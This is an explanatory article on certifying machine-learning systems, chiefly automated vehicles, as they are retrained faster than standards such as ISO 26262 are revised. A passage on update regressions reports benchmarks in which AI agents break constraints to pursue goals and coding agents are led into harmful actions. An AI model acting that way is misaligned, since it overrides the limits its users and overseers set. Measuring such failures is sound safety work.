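# Keeping safety standards current when the certified system changes faster than the standard

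## How certification works and why retraining disturbs it

Safety certification is the practice of checking a product against written requirements and formally stating that it meets them. Cars, aircraft, medical devices and many household goods go through some form of it. Assessors usually check and approve a fixed design (also called a frozen design), which is the exact version of a product, including its software and any trained model inside it. This works well for a kettle, because the maker wants the ten-thousandth unit to be the same as the first. Products built on machine learning fit this scheme poorly, because their makers may retrain them dozens of times before a committee revises the relevant standard once. Retraining means producing a new version of a model by training it again, on new data or with new settings. Regulators of cars, medical devices and aircraft have each found partial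 solutions. Developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models now face the same difficulty with much less regulatory history to draw on.

### Standards, laws and certificates

A standard is an agreed document that sets out rules or characteristics for repeated use. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, quotes the international definition, which requires consensus and approval by a recognised body. According to a note to that definition, standards are presumed to be acknowledged rules of technology partly because they are revised to keep pace with the state of the art. If revision falls behind, there is less reason to presume this.

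Many safety standards come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a non-governmental body whose national members nominate experts to draft texts in technical committees. Industry, regulators and consumer groups can all take part. A draft passes if two thirds of the committee's participating members vote for it and no more than a quarter of all votes go against it. Reaching agreement among so many parties can leave the final text without detail or specific criteria that some of them wanted, according to *What are Standards?*, a guide from the International Renewable Energy Agency.

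Following a standard is voluntary unless legislation or a contract requires it. A law that cites one edition of a standard may go on citing it after the committee has replaced it. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (Tambon, Laberge and colleagues, 2021) uses a common definition of certification, which is a third party's written assurance that a product, process or service conforms to specified requirements. ISO does not issue certificates itself. According to its *How to become a certification body*, independent and largely private bodies issue them in their own names.

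How quickly a standard becomes outdated depends a good deal on whether it prescribes a design or a level of performance. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a water pipe. A design standard might require copper of a given gauge and diameter, which excludes a manufacturer who would rather use steel. A performance standard sets the pressure the pipe must withstand and a test for it, but leaves the material open. Similarly, a requirement that a car stop for a pedestrian can still apply after several generations of software, while a requirement to check the software by one particular method may be outdated by the next generation.

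### The usual sequence

A camera-based emergency brake, for example, uses a model to pick out pedestrians in the image and brakes if one is in the car's path. The maker starts from requirements, some from the standard and some from its own study of what could go wrong. One might be that a car travelling at 50 km/h must stop for an adult crossing at night. Engineers design a system to meet these requirements, then collect evidence that it does. The evidence comes from tests that follow a set procedure, inspections that leave more room for professional judgement, and audits of the maker's records.

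An assessor independent of the maker then reviews the evidence. The assessor may be accredited, meaning that another body has vetted its competence. If the evidence is good enough, the assessor or a public authority issues a formal statement that the product fulfils the requirements. That statement covers one identified version, so identifying what was certified requires the car's software version number as well as its name.

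Things change after approval, and one safeguard is surveillance, which means repeating some of the checks at intervals. Carnahan and Phelps describe how the US Federal Communications Commission has private bodies certify radio transmitters and requires them to take samples from suppliers or shops, test them and report every year. Sampling shows whether the units on sale still match the design, but it helps less when the maker changes the design on purpose. The maker then needs an impact analysis, a study of which requirements, tests and safety claims the change affects, and so which of them the engineers must redo.

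Retraining deliberately changes the design, and the change can reach every vehicle in a fleet within days. A bad update can therefore put the same fault in every vehicle, while a worn factory tool spoils only some units. The International Transport Forum's *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025), a study of automated vehicles from an intergovernmental body with 69 member countries, raises the possibility that an update may set off a cluster of crashes with a common cause, which a model of random, independent failures would not predict.

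### Who gives permission, and for what

The European Union uses type approval, in which an authority approves a car's design before it goes on sale and all later units must match that design. The United States uses self-certification, in which manufacturers declare that their vehicles comply and sell them without an authority's approval, according to the European Transport Safety Council's *Comparative Overview EU-US Vehicle Standards*.

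Type approval already has a procedure for change. Under *Regulation (EU) 2018/858 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2018), a manufacturer's approval is based on a package of information about the design. If that information changes and the authority needs further inspections or tests to confirm that the vehicle still complies, the amended approval becomes an "extension". This procedure is sensible for a new headlamp or a heavier axle, but when a model's maker retrains it every month, the authority has to decide every month whether new tests are necessary, and it may have little evidence on which to base that decision.

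In the United States, NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, neither certifies vehicles nor issues approval labels, though it has run a programme of compliance tests since 1968. NHTSA's *Recommended Best Practices for Importers of Motor Vehicles and Motor Vehicle Equipment* defends this arrangement on grounds of speed and cost, arguing that makers can bring safety improvements to market quickly because they do not wait for lengthy government tests. This is an advantage for a product that changes often, but it also means that no outsider has to examine a new version before it reaches the public. Carnahan and Phelps write that a supplier's own declaration generally suits cases where failure would do little harm, or where there are suitable penalties and ways of getting bad products off the market. Because a car that fails can kill, self-certification of cars has to rely on penalties and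 withdrawals.

A separate choice is whether to certify the product or the process that makes it. Certification to ISO 9001, the widely used standard for quality management, covers the process. Auditors examine the company's documented procedures and return regularly to check that staff follow them. A process certificate stays valid through retraining fairly easily, because retraining is one of the activities the procedures govern. But a company can follow good procedures and still release a bad model. A product certificate gives more direct evidence about the product in use, but only while that product stays the same.

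### What a trained model is

In ordinary software, a programmer writes the rules. If the car should brake for an obstacle less than 20 metres ahead, a line of code contains the number 20, and an assessor can find it, question it and trace what depends on it. Tambon and colleagues call this approach deductive, in contrast to machine learning, which is inductive because it derives the rules from examples.

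Most current systems use neural networks. A network consists of layers of simple units, each of which multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the results and passes a value to the next layer. During training, an algorithm repeatedly runs examples through the network, measures the error in the output and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. The finished model is a very large table of weights and a fairly short program that does the arithmetic. Retraining can leave the program unchanged, and an assessor who reads it will learn how the arithmetic works but almost nothing about whether the car recognises a child behind a parked van. The International Transport Forum notes more generally that even when the code is open to inspection, a trained observer, or the designer, may be unable to explain why the system produced a given output.

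Tambon and colleagues point out that specifications for machine-learning software must cover the training data and the learning process as well as the code, so most older standards fit poorly. They reviewed 217 papers published between 2015 and 2020 and concluded that no certification method for such software yet existed. Standards bodies have since published documents meant to fill the gap. Certification also depends on evidence of how a model behaves, and if nobody can derive that behaviour by reading the model, confidence has to come largely from running it. Test results strictly apply only to the version tested. After retraining, the new version may do better on average and still contain regressions, which are cases that the old version handled correctly and the new one gets wrong. A pedestrian detector given thousands of extra night-time images could improve at night and begin to miss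 some people in low winter sun.

### Four kinds of change

The word "update" covers changes that disturb an approval to very different degrees.

A bug fix changes hand-written code but not the model. Suppose a programmer finds that the software converts the camera's distance estimate into the wrong unit before sending it to the brakes. The correction is a few characters long, and engineers can trace which functions use the result. But a bug fix can still cause problems in a system that contains a model. The International Transport Forum warns that conventional software updates and new hardware, such as a replacement laser scanner, interact with the learned part and may make the system operate unsafely in ways nobody anticipated. For example, a fix that slightly brightens the camera image gives the model inputs unlike those it was trained on.

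Retraining on new data changes the network's weights, possibly all of them, but not its structure or the program, so comparing the old and new source code shows no difference. The requirements still apply and engineers can rerun the same tests, but how far the old results still count is a statistical question with no simple answer.

A new architecture is a larger change, in which the maker rearranges the network or merges separate models for seeing and planning into one. Some earlier tests then no longer apply, because there is no separate pedestrian detector to test. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, offer a useful way to judge how much a change affects the safety case. If an updated component's output still has the form and reliability guaranteed to the components connected to it, engineers may need to re-check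 only that component. If the boundary between components moves, several downstream safety claims may become invalid at once. Zheng and colleagues present this as a research agenda, though, and say that principled rules for deciding which evidence remains valid have yet to be developed.

Online learning is the hardest case because the model updates its parameters during use, with no separate release for an assessor to examine. Two cars that left the factory identical may behave differently a month later.

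### What to certify, and when

Under the heading "What and when to certify?", the International Transport Forum argues that the AI code in an automated vehicle is neither stable nor fixed. The code may reconfigure itself in response to data from its own operation, so that the original certificate no longer describes the system in use. This also affects the certification of parts that have not changed. If an automated brake passed its tests alongside one version of the hazard detector, those tests no longer cover the brake once the detector behaves differently.

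In the terms used above, this argument is about online learning, though the Forum applies it rather freely to automated vehicles as a whole. A maker that retrains its model in a data centre and ships numbered versions is in a better position, because each version is fixed before release and can be tested then. But retraining removes the expectation that such releases will be rare.

The Forum also compares vehicles with human drivers. A driving test does not prove that a new driver is safe, but society accepts this fairly limited check partly because people tend to improve with experience. AI models do not turn experience into safe behaviour in the same way, so a single initial test is a weaker basis for trusting them. The report therefore suggests regular recertification, like renewing a licence, and fresh certification whenever hardware or software changes "significantly beyond a certain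 threshold", but it gives no figure for the threshold. For a retrained model, it is unclear even what to measure, since a small change in the weights can greatly alter behaviour in a few situations, while a large change may have very little effect.

### An old standard and an old certificate

People often confuse two separate delays. The standard may be too old for the technology, because it predates a technique and contains no suitable test for it. Or the certificate may be too old for the product, because the version in use is no longer the one the assessor examined.

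An invented example keeps them apart. A maker releases a new version of its braking software every four weeks. The committee behind the relevant standard starts a revision one year after publishing the first edition, and takes three years over it, the default period for developing a standard in an older planning chart from ISO. (The accelerated track in the same chart takes two.)

| Time since first approval | Standard | Version in use | Version on the certificate |
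|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Edition 1 published | 1 | 1 |
| 4 weeks | Edition 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 24 weeks | Edition 1, no tests for the new architecture | 7, the first with a new architecture | 1 |
| 1 year | Edition 1, revision begins | 14 | 1 |
| 2 years | Edition 1, revision under way | 27, newly assessed | 27 |
| 4 years | Edition 2 published | 53 | 27 |

The certificate goes out of date after four weeks, when the standard is still nearly new. At two years the maker pays for a full reassessment, which makes the certificate current for another four weeks, but the assessor has to judge a new architecture by a standard that wasn't written with it in mind. The standard is brought up to date at four years, but this doesn't renew the certificate, which is by then 26 versions behind.

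The law can prolong both delays. Under Regulation (EU) 2018/858, the manufacturer issues a certificate of conformity for each vehicle, stating that it complied with the rules in force when it was produced. This is fair to manufacturers, who cannot build to rules that do not exist yet, and it would do little harm if cars never changed after leaving the factory. But a car that receives new software for ten years can end up far from both its approved design and the current rules for new models. A faster committee would help keep the rules up to date, but dealing with the gap between the approved design and the software in use also requires a way to assess changes that arrive every few weeks, or to authorise them in advance.

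## How much safety evidence a retrained model inherits

An approval rests partly on a record of use without serious failure, and a retrained model has no such record of its own. The missing record matters more when the safety claim needs a longer one, and claims about rare events such as road deaths need a very long one.

### The zero-failure formula

Suppose a car has a fixed probability p of a fatal crash in each mile, and that one mile has no effect on the next. The chance of driving n miles without a death is then (1 − p)^n. To show that the true rate is below p, the maker has to drive far enough that a car with rate p would probably have killed someone by then. For a confidence level C, the chance that such a car still has a clean record must be no more than 1 − C:

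(1 − p)^n ≤ 1 − C

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p). When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

n ≈ −ln(1 − C) / p

At 95% confidence the top of the fraction is almost exactly 3, so the number of failure-free miles, hours or test cases the maker needs is about 3 divided by the failure rate. (ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for electronic safety, has its own table of service hours for arguments from past use.) A model that passes 10,000 independent test cases without a failure has shown a failure rate below about 3 in 10,000, which is still far above the rates that matter for road deaths.

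*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock at the US research institute RAND, applied the formula to cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to do this. Injuries are more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so the same test for injuries would take about 3.9 million miles without one. Estimating the death rate to within 20%, instead of only showing that it is below a limit, would take 8.8 billion miles.

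The 275 million miles are a minimum, sufficient only if nobody dies. Even a car ten times safer than human drivers has about a one in four chance of at least one death over that distance, and a single death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles.

The formula also assumes that the car and its use stay the same. Lorenzo Strigini, a reliability researcher quoted in Jones's mailing-list post *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), makes this point and adds that RAND's conclusion is right if mileage is the only evidence. The assumption that miles are independent also matters more than it seems to. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) compares confidence with and without it. With independence, confidence climbs towards certainty as failure-free tests accumulate. For a sceptic who does not accept independence, confidence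 grows more slowly, peaks and eventually falls.

### Repeating the test for every release

Robotaxi fleets are now much larger than RAND's hypothetical hundred cars. Waymo, the largest American operator, adds 50 million autonomous miles a quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). At that pace, driving 275 million miles takes about sixteen months. If Waymo released a new model every four weeks, as in the invented example above, each version would cover about 15 million miles. Even with no deaths, that mileage would only support a claim of fewer than about 19.5 deaths per 100 million miles, some 18 times the human rate.

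Fleet growth will shorten the test, but not enough. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf) put Waymo's fleet at roughly 4,000 cars in October 2026. If it reaches 20,000 and each car drives as much as now, the test would still take more than three months per release. Smaller operators would need much longer. Tesla's robotaxis passed 10 million autonomous miles in December 2026, and *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* (Kothari) notes that this total may include supervised driving. For all these operators, most of the miles come from carrying passengers, so the public is exposed to a new version before the evidence arrives.

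### Carrying old evidence forward

Restarting the count of miles driven at zero with each release treats the new version as unrelated to the old one, though the maker has usually trained it for the same task, largely on the same data, and installed it in the same car. But counting all the old miles as if the new version had driven them ignores regressions. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, criticise current practice for often choosing one of these extremes.

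Strigini, Peter Bishop, Andrey Povyakalo and colleagues have developed a middle way called conservative Bayesian inference. Ordinary Bayesian inference starts with a prior, a probability distribution over possible failure rates, and updates it with test results. When testing finds few or no failures, the result depends heavily on the prior, which nobody can justify in every detail. In the conservative version, assessors state only the few beliefs they can defend, and the calculation uses the prior that fits those beliefs and gives the least favourable result.

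*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako, Strigini and colleagues, 2020) applied the method to RAND's problem. Suppose assessors are 90% confident, before any road testing, that a car is a hundred times safer than human drivers. The least favourable prior puts the other 10% on a car only just worse than human drivers, because that car takes the most clean miles (miles without a death) to rule out. The odds in favour of the safe car start at 9 to 1, and 95% confidence requires odds of 19 to 1. Driving n clean miles multiplies the odds by about e^(pn), where p is the human death rate per mile, so reaching 19 to 1 takes about 69 million miles instead of 275 million. With only 10% initial confidence, the requirement rises to 476 million.

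For a new version, Zhao and colleagues add one more belief: how confident the assessors are that it is no worse than the old one. If the old version has driven its 69 million miles without a death, the new one needs the following:

| Belief that the new version is no worse | Further clean miles needed | Time at 50 million miles a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | 0 | None |
| 99% | About 19 million | About 5 weeks |
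| 80% | About 170 million | About 10 months |

A 1% doubt adds many miles to the requirement because it allows for the possibility that the old version was almost perfect and the new one is unacceptable. The old version's clean record is no evidence against this possibility, since an almost perfect car would have a clean record. Each further clean mile by the old version makes the possibility relatively more likely, an effect that Zhao and colleagues call "too good to be true". With 99% belief, a longer old record still helps, and by their formula about 93 million old miles would remove the need for new ones. With 80% belief, no record of the old version, however long, brings the requirement below about 160 million miles.

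In the last row of the table, the new version needs more miles than the old one did. This is because the assessors had strong direct grounds for trusting the old version, such as verification of its safety systems, and the calculation for the new version replaces those grounds with a weaker comparison. If the same grounds hold for the new version, assessors should use them.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2026) give a smaller example of how old evidence loses value. The car stays the same but moves from winter to summer driving, which has fewer dangerous situations. In their calculation, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones, and the benefit levels off as more winter scenarios are added. They leave software updates to future work.

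The method can also reduce the risk of collecting the missing miles. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes how Bishop and colleagues link the method to staged deployment. The operator restricts use at first and predicts safe operation only for a limited period. As clean miles accumulate, the prediction gets stronger and the operator can expand use.

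### What the belief must rest on

These savings are justified only to the extent that the belief behind them is. For a single version, Zhao and colleagues suggest basing confidence on failure-free simulation, on the long-term record of similar systems verified in similar ways, and above all on safety systems that do not use machine learning. A simple subsystem that brings the car to a safe stop can be verified conventionally, and retraining the driving model does not change its code. But its past success is only partial evidence that it will work with the retrained model, because it now has to catch different mistakes.

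Confidence that a new version is no worse also requires evidence about updates. One source is the maker's record of how many earlier retrainings made the car less safe. As a rough guide, under the zero-failure formula, about 300 consecutive updates that didn't make the car less safe would support 99% belief, which would take 23 years at one release every four weeks. A maker could support 80% belief after about a year, but the table shows that this helps little. History alone is therefore not enough, and most of the evidence has to come from comparing the two versions directly, usually by running both on the same test cases.

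### How a better average can hide regressions

Suppose the old model gets 9,500 of 10,000 test cases right and the new one gets 9,600 right.

| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 9,350 | 150 | 9,500 |
| Old model wrong | 250 | 250 | 500 |
| Total | 9,600 | 400 | 10,000 |

On a test of 10,000 cases, a retrained model's accuracy rises from 95% to 96%. Errors fall by a fifth, and the difference is far too large to be due to chance. Yet the new model fails 150 cases that the old one handled, and these make up more than a third of its errors. The two accuracy figures alone can't show this, because they would be the same if the new model had fixed 100 errors and introduced none, or fixed 500 and introduced 400.

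Where the losses fall also matters. Say 400 of the cases show pedestrians in low winter sun, and the old model got 380 of them right. If 60 of the 150 losses are in this group and none of the gains are, accuracy there drops from 95% to 80% even though overall accuracy improves. "No worse" in the Bayesian calculation refers to the rate of deaths on the road, and a few losses like these could outweigh many gains on pedestrians who were never in the car's path.

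### Regressions in experiments

Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, named such losses "negative flips" and measured them in image classifiers. Two copies of the same network, trained on the same images from different random starting weights, both reached 78.3% accuracy but differed on 10.4% of the test images. In another pair, with a smaller network, the second copy misclassified about 9% of the images the first had got right (6.44% of all test images), although the overall error rate hardly changed.

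When Yan and colleagues doubled the number of training images per category, the error rate fell from 28.58% to 23.65%, but 3.98% of the test images were still ones that the old model had classified correctly and the new model got wrong. Starting the new training from the old weights did not prevent these losses either. Yan and colleagues reduced them by penalising the new model for departing from the old model's outputs, with a heavier penalty on images the old model had classified correctly. This cut the losses in the smaller-network pair from 6.44% to 2.35%, but the overall error rate was slightly higher. Averaging the outputs of 16 networks cut the losses to 1.70%, but it requires the maker to run all 16 networks.

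Language models show similar losses. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) compared successive releases of small open models. Moving from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 raised accuracy by 2.1 percentage points on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, but the new model missed 365 of the 1,245 questions the old one had answered correctly, or 29%. On school mathematics problems, accuracy rose by 3.1 points and the new model missed only 31 of 1,196, or 2.6%. The 29% and 2.6% are shares of the questions the old model answered correctly, so they are comparable with the 9% above, not the 6.44%.

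Some of the 365 were probably lucky guesses by the old model. To filter out such guesses, Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, asked each model every question ten times and counted only changes too large to be noise. Accuracy on 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions rose by 1.6 points between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, but the newer model did reliably better on 11.0% of the questions and reliably worse on 10.3%. Physics was among the subjects that got worse. Asking each question only once missed 42% of the questions that had really changed. This evidence is limited because the models were small and, in a second comparison, between Qwen versions, the losses could have been due to chance.

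Losses also depend on how people use the model. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) examines a system that judges whether search results are relevant, and finds many more regressions after a model upgrade when the system uses one standard prompt than when it uses another. A maker therefore cannot rely on a regression rate from someone else's tests of the same model.

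For the Bayesian argument, results on safety matter more than results on exam questions, and the safety results are mixed. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tests old and new models from nine product families on the same 40 scenarios and counts how often they break constraints in pursuit of a goal. The rate fell in five families and rose in four, including by 22.8 percentage points for Grok and 14.9 for GPT. In *V³AST-Bench* (2026), which tests whether coding agents can be led into harmful actions, almost all the updates were improvements. Claude Opus 4.8 was not compromised in 227 test combinations where Opus 4.6 had been, and was compromised in only seven where Opus 4.6 had not been. For two Qwen models, the figures were 310 and five.

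Language models are not cars, but the worse of these records can be put into the calculation for cars as an illustration. If assessors knew only that five of nine updates did no harm, their belief would be about 56%. The formula of Zhao and colleagues would then require about 280 million new miles. This is slightly more than RAND's figure, so the old version's record would not have reduced the number of miles required.

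Comparing only two versions can also mislead. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) tracks the security of code written by successive models. Three model families improved between their first and newest versions but got worse in between. A maker that checks only every twentieth release against the last certified one could miss a similar decline between checks.

### Whether everything must be revalidated

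Morikawa and Matsubara (2020), in *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, reject the idea that a retrained model can inherit part of its predecessor's safety evidence. They argue that the whole system needs revalidation after any retraining, because engineers can hardly understand a trained model's internal structure and so impact analysis "cannot be done with fine grain". They state this in a table of technical problems and offer no experiment to support it.

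Later experiments mostly support their premise. If retraining on identical data changes one answer in ten, an engineer can't work out which pedestrians the new model will miss from a list of changes to the data. Sheng and Lu tried to predict losses from the models' confidence and from several measures of how much the new model differed from the old one. No signal worked best across all tasks and updates, and combining signals rarely helped. Experience with one model family doesn't transfer well to another either, since Cacioli found almost no relation between the questions whose answers changed in Llama and those whose answers changed in Qwen.

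The conclusion is too strong, however, because revalidation can mean two different things. Rerunning every recorded test on the new version is practical, and given the evidence above it seems a reasonable minimum. Engineers can also sort the lost cases by weather, road or type of pedestrian and direct new tests at those conditions, which provides a kind of impact analysis after the fact. Repeating 275 million miles of driving for every release is impractical, so developers must either carry some old evidence forward or make no claim about deaths.

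Retraining does not always change the whole system. In one of the designs Morikawa and Matsubara propose, a separate monitor outside the model stops the system or substitutes a safe output when it detects danger. If the monitor is independent enough, the safety requirement applies to the monitor instead of the model. After retraining, engineers would have to check that the monitor can handle the new model's mistakes, but they would not have to verify the monitor's code again. This is impact analysis at the level of components, and it fits the rule from Zheng and colleagues that a stable boundary between components limits what needs re-checking. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, covers tracing such changes through a safety case. For changes inside the model, Morikawa and Matsubara are right that testing is the only option.

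### Monitored retraining after deployment

A model that learns online has no separate release to test, so the checks have to run alongside it. *Assurance for Deployed Continual Learning Systems* (Goodman, O'Shea and colleagues, 2023) describes a prototype built for the US Navy, which hopes to track aircraft on carrier decks. Several small image classifiers vote on each image, and a manager weighs their answers by how trustworthy they seem. Each classifier has a reserve set of weights and an active set that keeps learning. The active set can replace the reserve only after it meets performance and safety standards and, if the operator wishes, a person approves it.

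The test used images of handwritten digits, which the researchers gradually rotated. Without retraining, a classifier trained on digits turned by up to 10 degrees scored 100% on slightly greater rotations but 22% on rotations between 90 and 120 degrees. Retraining kept accuracy up well beyond the original range when the images changed slowly, and the monitor raised an alarm for the versions that adapted too slowly or not at all, but retraining made no significant difference when the images changed quickly. The researchers ran each trial three times and left certification for future experiments, so this is early evidence from a very simple task.

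In use, nobody labels the incoming images, so the monitor cannot measure the model's accuracy and has to infer it from trust scores. In these trials the scores fell when accuracy fell, but a model can also be confident and wrong. Sheng and Lu sent the riskiest tenth of programming tasks back to an old version of Google's Gemma. Choosing those tasks by the new version's confidence caught none of its 17 regressions. Comparing the two versions' outputs caught five, but this requires the operator to keep the old version running.

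## ISO 26262 and its supplement for machine learning, ISO/PAS 8800

ISO 26262 is the car industry's main standard for functional safety, which means protection against hazards caused by malfunctioning electronics or software, such as a short circuit that applies the brakes on a motorway or a programming error that disables them. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 9*, a draft for the coming third edition, keeps this scope and excludes "nominal performance", meaning how well a system does its job when nothing has malfunctioned. If a pedestrian detector works as built but still misses somebody, the hazard falls mainly under another standard, ISO 21448. This boundary is awkward for trained models because many of their mistakes involve no broken part and no line of code that a programmer could correct.

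### From hazard to integrity level

The maker lists the hazardous events that a malfunction could cause and scores each one in three ways. Severity is how bad the injuries could be. Exposure is how often the car is in a situation where the malfunction would be dangerous. Controllability is how likely the driver or someone else on the road is to prevent the harm.

| Score | Severity | Exposure | Controllability |
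|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Light or moderate injuries | Very rare situations | At least 99% of people can avoid harm |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | Under 1% of driving time | At least 90% can |
| 3 | Fatal injuries, or survival uncertain | 1% to 10% | Fewer than 90% can |
| 4 | – | Over 10% | – |

Together the scores give an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A for the lowest risk to D for the highest. The standard sets the level with a table, but adding the scores gives the same result: a total of 10 is level D, 9 is C, 8 is B and 7 is A. A lower total requires only the company's ordinary quality management.

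Suppose a fault makes an emergency brake stop the car abruptly at motorway speed. People could die (3), motorway driving is common (4) and the drivers behind have little chance to react (3), so the hazard is rated level D. The scores describe the whole situation, so they can change even when the electronics do not. If an update allows the driver to stop watching the road, the maker can no longer rely on the driver as a safeguard, and a hazard at level C may move up to D.

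Every requirement that guards against the hazard inherits the hazard's level, as does every component that implements the requirement. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* explains that the level sets how rigorous the development and checking must be, and how independent the checkers. Hardware can fail at random, so the standard limits its failure rate. Software errors are usually systematic, because they come from bad requirements or bad code, and *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) describes wide agreement that software quality depends above all on the development process.

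The standard therefore controls software mainly through lists of methods. For each level, it rates a method "highly recommended", "recommended" or neither. In the list for handling errors, for example, graceful degradation (dropping some functions to keep the essential ones running) is the only highly recommended method at level C. At level D, running independent systems in parallel is also highly recommended. None of these lists gives a permitted error rate, which leaves a gap for trained models, because they are software that always makes some errors.

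### Three editions

The first edition of ISO 26262 appeared in 2011 and applied to passenger cars of up to 3,500 kg, according to BSI's *Road vehicles functional safety concept phase*. The second edition, published in December 2018, extended the standard to trucks, buses, trailers and motorcycles and added a part on semiconductors, according to itemis' *ISO 26262*.

Preparation for the third edition of ISO 26262 began in autumn 2023. *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024), from the testing and certification company UL, forecast publication in 2027. It reported plans to adapt Part 6, on software, to machine learning, to extend an annex on configuration and to add guidelines for training data. Work on Part 3 started on 21 October 2024, according to the German standards institute's project listing (DIN, *Road vehicles*). Part 9 was still a working draft when its second round of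 comments closed in March 2026, and Part 7 has reached the same stage (ISO, *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 7*). A text then has to win consensus as a committee draft and pass two votes among the national members (ISO, 2026), so publication in 2027 would leave little room for delay. Even if the third edition is published that year, a maker that releases a model every four weeks will have shipped about 117 versions since the second edition.

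The drafts also exempt systems that are already on sale or in development when the new edition appears. If the maker later alters such a system, the maker follows a shortened version of the standard's procedure, tailored to the alteration. This is sensible for a replacement sensor, but for retraining it leaves the maker to decide how large an alteration the new weights are.

### How many of the methods fit a trained model

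In *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) reviewed the 75 software methods in Part 6 of the standard's first edition. They focused on the 34 that apply to single software units, because they assumed engineers would use machine learning inside units and ordinary code to connect them. They sorted these methods into three groups.

Some of the methods in ISO 26262 work on a trained model unchanged, mostly because they treat the software as a black box. A tester can try inputs at the edge of the permitted range without knowing what is inside. Fault injection also works, since the tester can break connections in a network or change its weights at random. Other methods need adapting. In a walk-through, for instance, colleagues read the code together, but nobody can read a table of weights that way. The rest, such as the rule against using one variable name for several things,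 make sense only for code. About 40% of the unit-level methods (roughly 14 of the 34) were in this last group. Many highly recommended methods do carry over, but mostly at the lower risk levels.

Salay and colleagues also describe a problem that matters more than the count, drawing on earlier work by Spanfelner and others. ISO 26262 follows the V-model, in which engineers refine requirements step by step into a design and then code, and test each step against its specification. This assumes that someone can write the specification. Nobody has a complete set of rules for what a pedestrian looks like, so developers use training images instead, and these are always incomplete.

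Salay and colleagues recommended relaxing the requirement for a complete specification for perception tasks, but keeping it for tasks that engineers can specify. Partial specifications would still help. For example, if no pedestrian is over nine feet tall, the system can reject any detection of a taller one. They also wanted requirements for the coverage of training data, tools for finding faults specific to machine learning, and a broader definition of hazard that would include drivers trusting the automation too much. For high safety integrity levels, they doubted that better training data alone could reduce errors enough, and called for safeguards such as two recognisers with different models and training sets. The standard could also state the purpose of each method instead of naming the method. A rule on variable names, for example, would become a requirement to use accepted ways of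 making the design clear, which would stay current for longer.

The researchers advised most firmly against "end-to-end" systems, in which one network turns camera images directly into steering commands. Engineers may find parts of such a network that seem to detect lanes or plan a path, but these parts arise during training, and retraining on slightly different data can rearrange them. An assessor who approved them in one version might not find them in the next. The analysis predates the 2018 edition of ISO 26262, and the sorting rests on the researchers' judgement, but the objection to reusing an assessment of a network's internal parts does not depend on the edition.

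### When the maker changes the design

The standard's rules for changes are in ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8* (2018). The process starts with a plan and a change request, followed by analysis and evaluation of the request, then implementation and documentation.

Suppose the maker of the emergency brake wants to retrain its pedestrian detector with more night-time images. An engineer files a change request that identifies the current version and gives the reason. The impact analysis lists what the change affects. The brake hardware and the requirement to stop for pedestrians stay the same, but the description of the training data, the test results and the safety analysis of the detector need new versions. Authorised staff accept, reject or postpone the request. If the change affects safety, the maker must also renew the relevant confirmation measures before release. These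 measures are reviews of key documents, audits of the process and an overall safety assessment. At the higher levels, the people who carry them out must be more independent of the project.

Nothing in this sequence rules out retraining. It does assume that the analysis can separate what has changed from what has not, and inside a neural network that is hardly possible. The amount of work per release then depends on how the maker argued for safety in the first place. Morikawa and Matsubara compared five approaches:

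| Basis of the safety argument | Work after retraining |
|---|---|
| Separate monitor that can stop the system | Test the model and monitor together again |
| Three or more independent models | Test the retrained model, then the whole group |
| Assessed learning process | Reassess the retraining |
| Measured rate of dangerous outputs | Measure again and reassess |
| Proven in use | Retraining not allowed |

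Morikawa and Matsubara rate the monitor as needing the least work after retraining, although it adds hardware cost. Measuring dangerous outputs requires more testing than their comparison suggests. They borrow limits from a specification for safety sensors in machinery, which allows 2.5 dangerous outputs per 100 million demands at the second-highest of that field's four integrity levels. By the zero-failure formula, every release would have to complete about 120 million independent test cases without a failure to show this at 95% confidence.

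### Credit for past use

"Proven in use" lets a maker skip some or all of the standard's development requirements for a component that has already served long enough without trouble. The component can be a whole system, a piece of hardware or a piece of software. Schlummer (2012), in *Beitrag zur Entwicklung einer alternativen Vorgehensweise für eine Proven-in-Use-Argumentation in der Automobilindustrie*, a German dissertation on this route, gives the limits and the formula:

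t = T × χ²(C; 2f + 2) / 2

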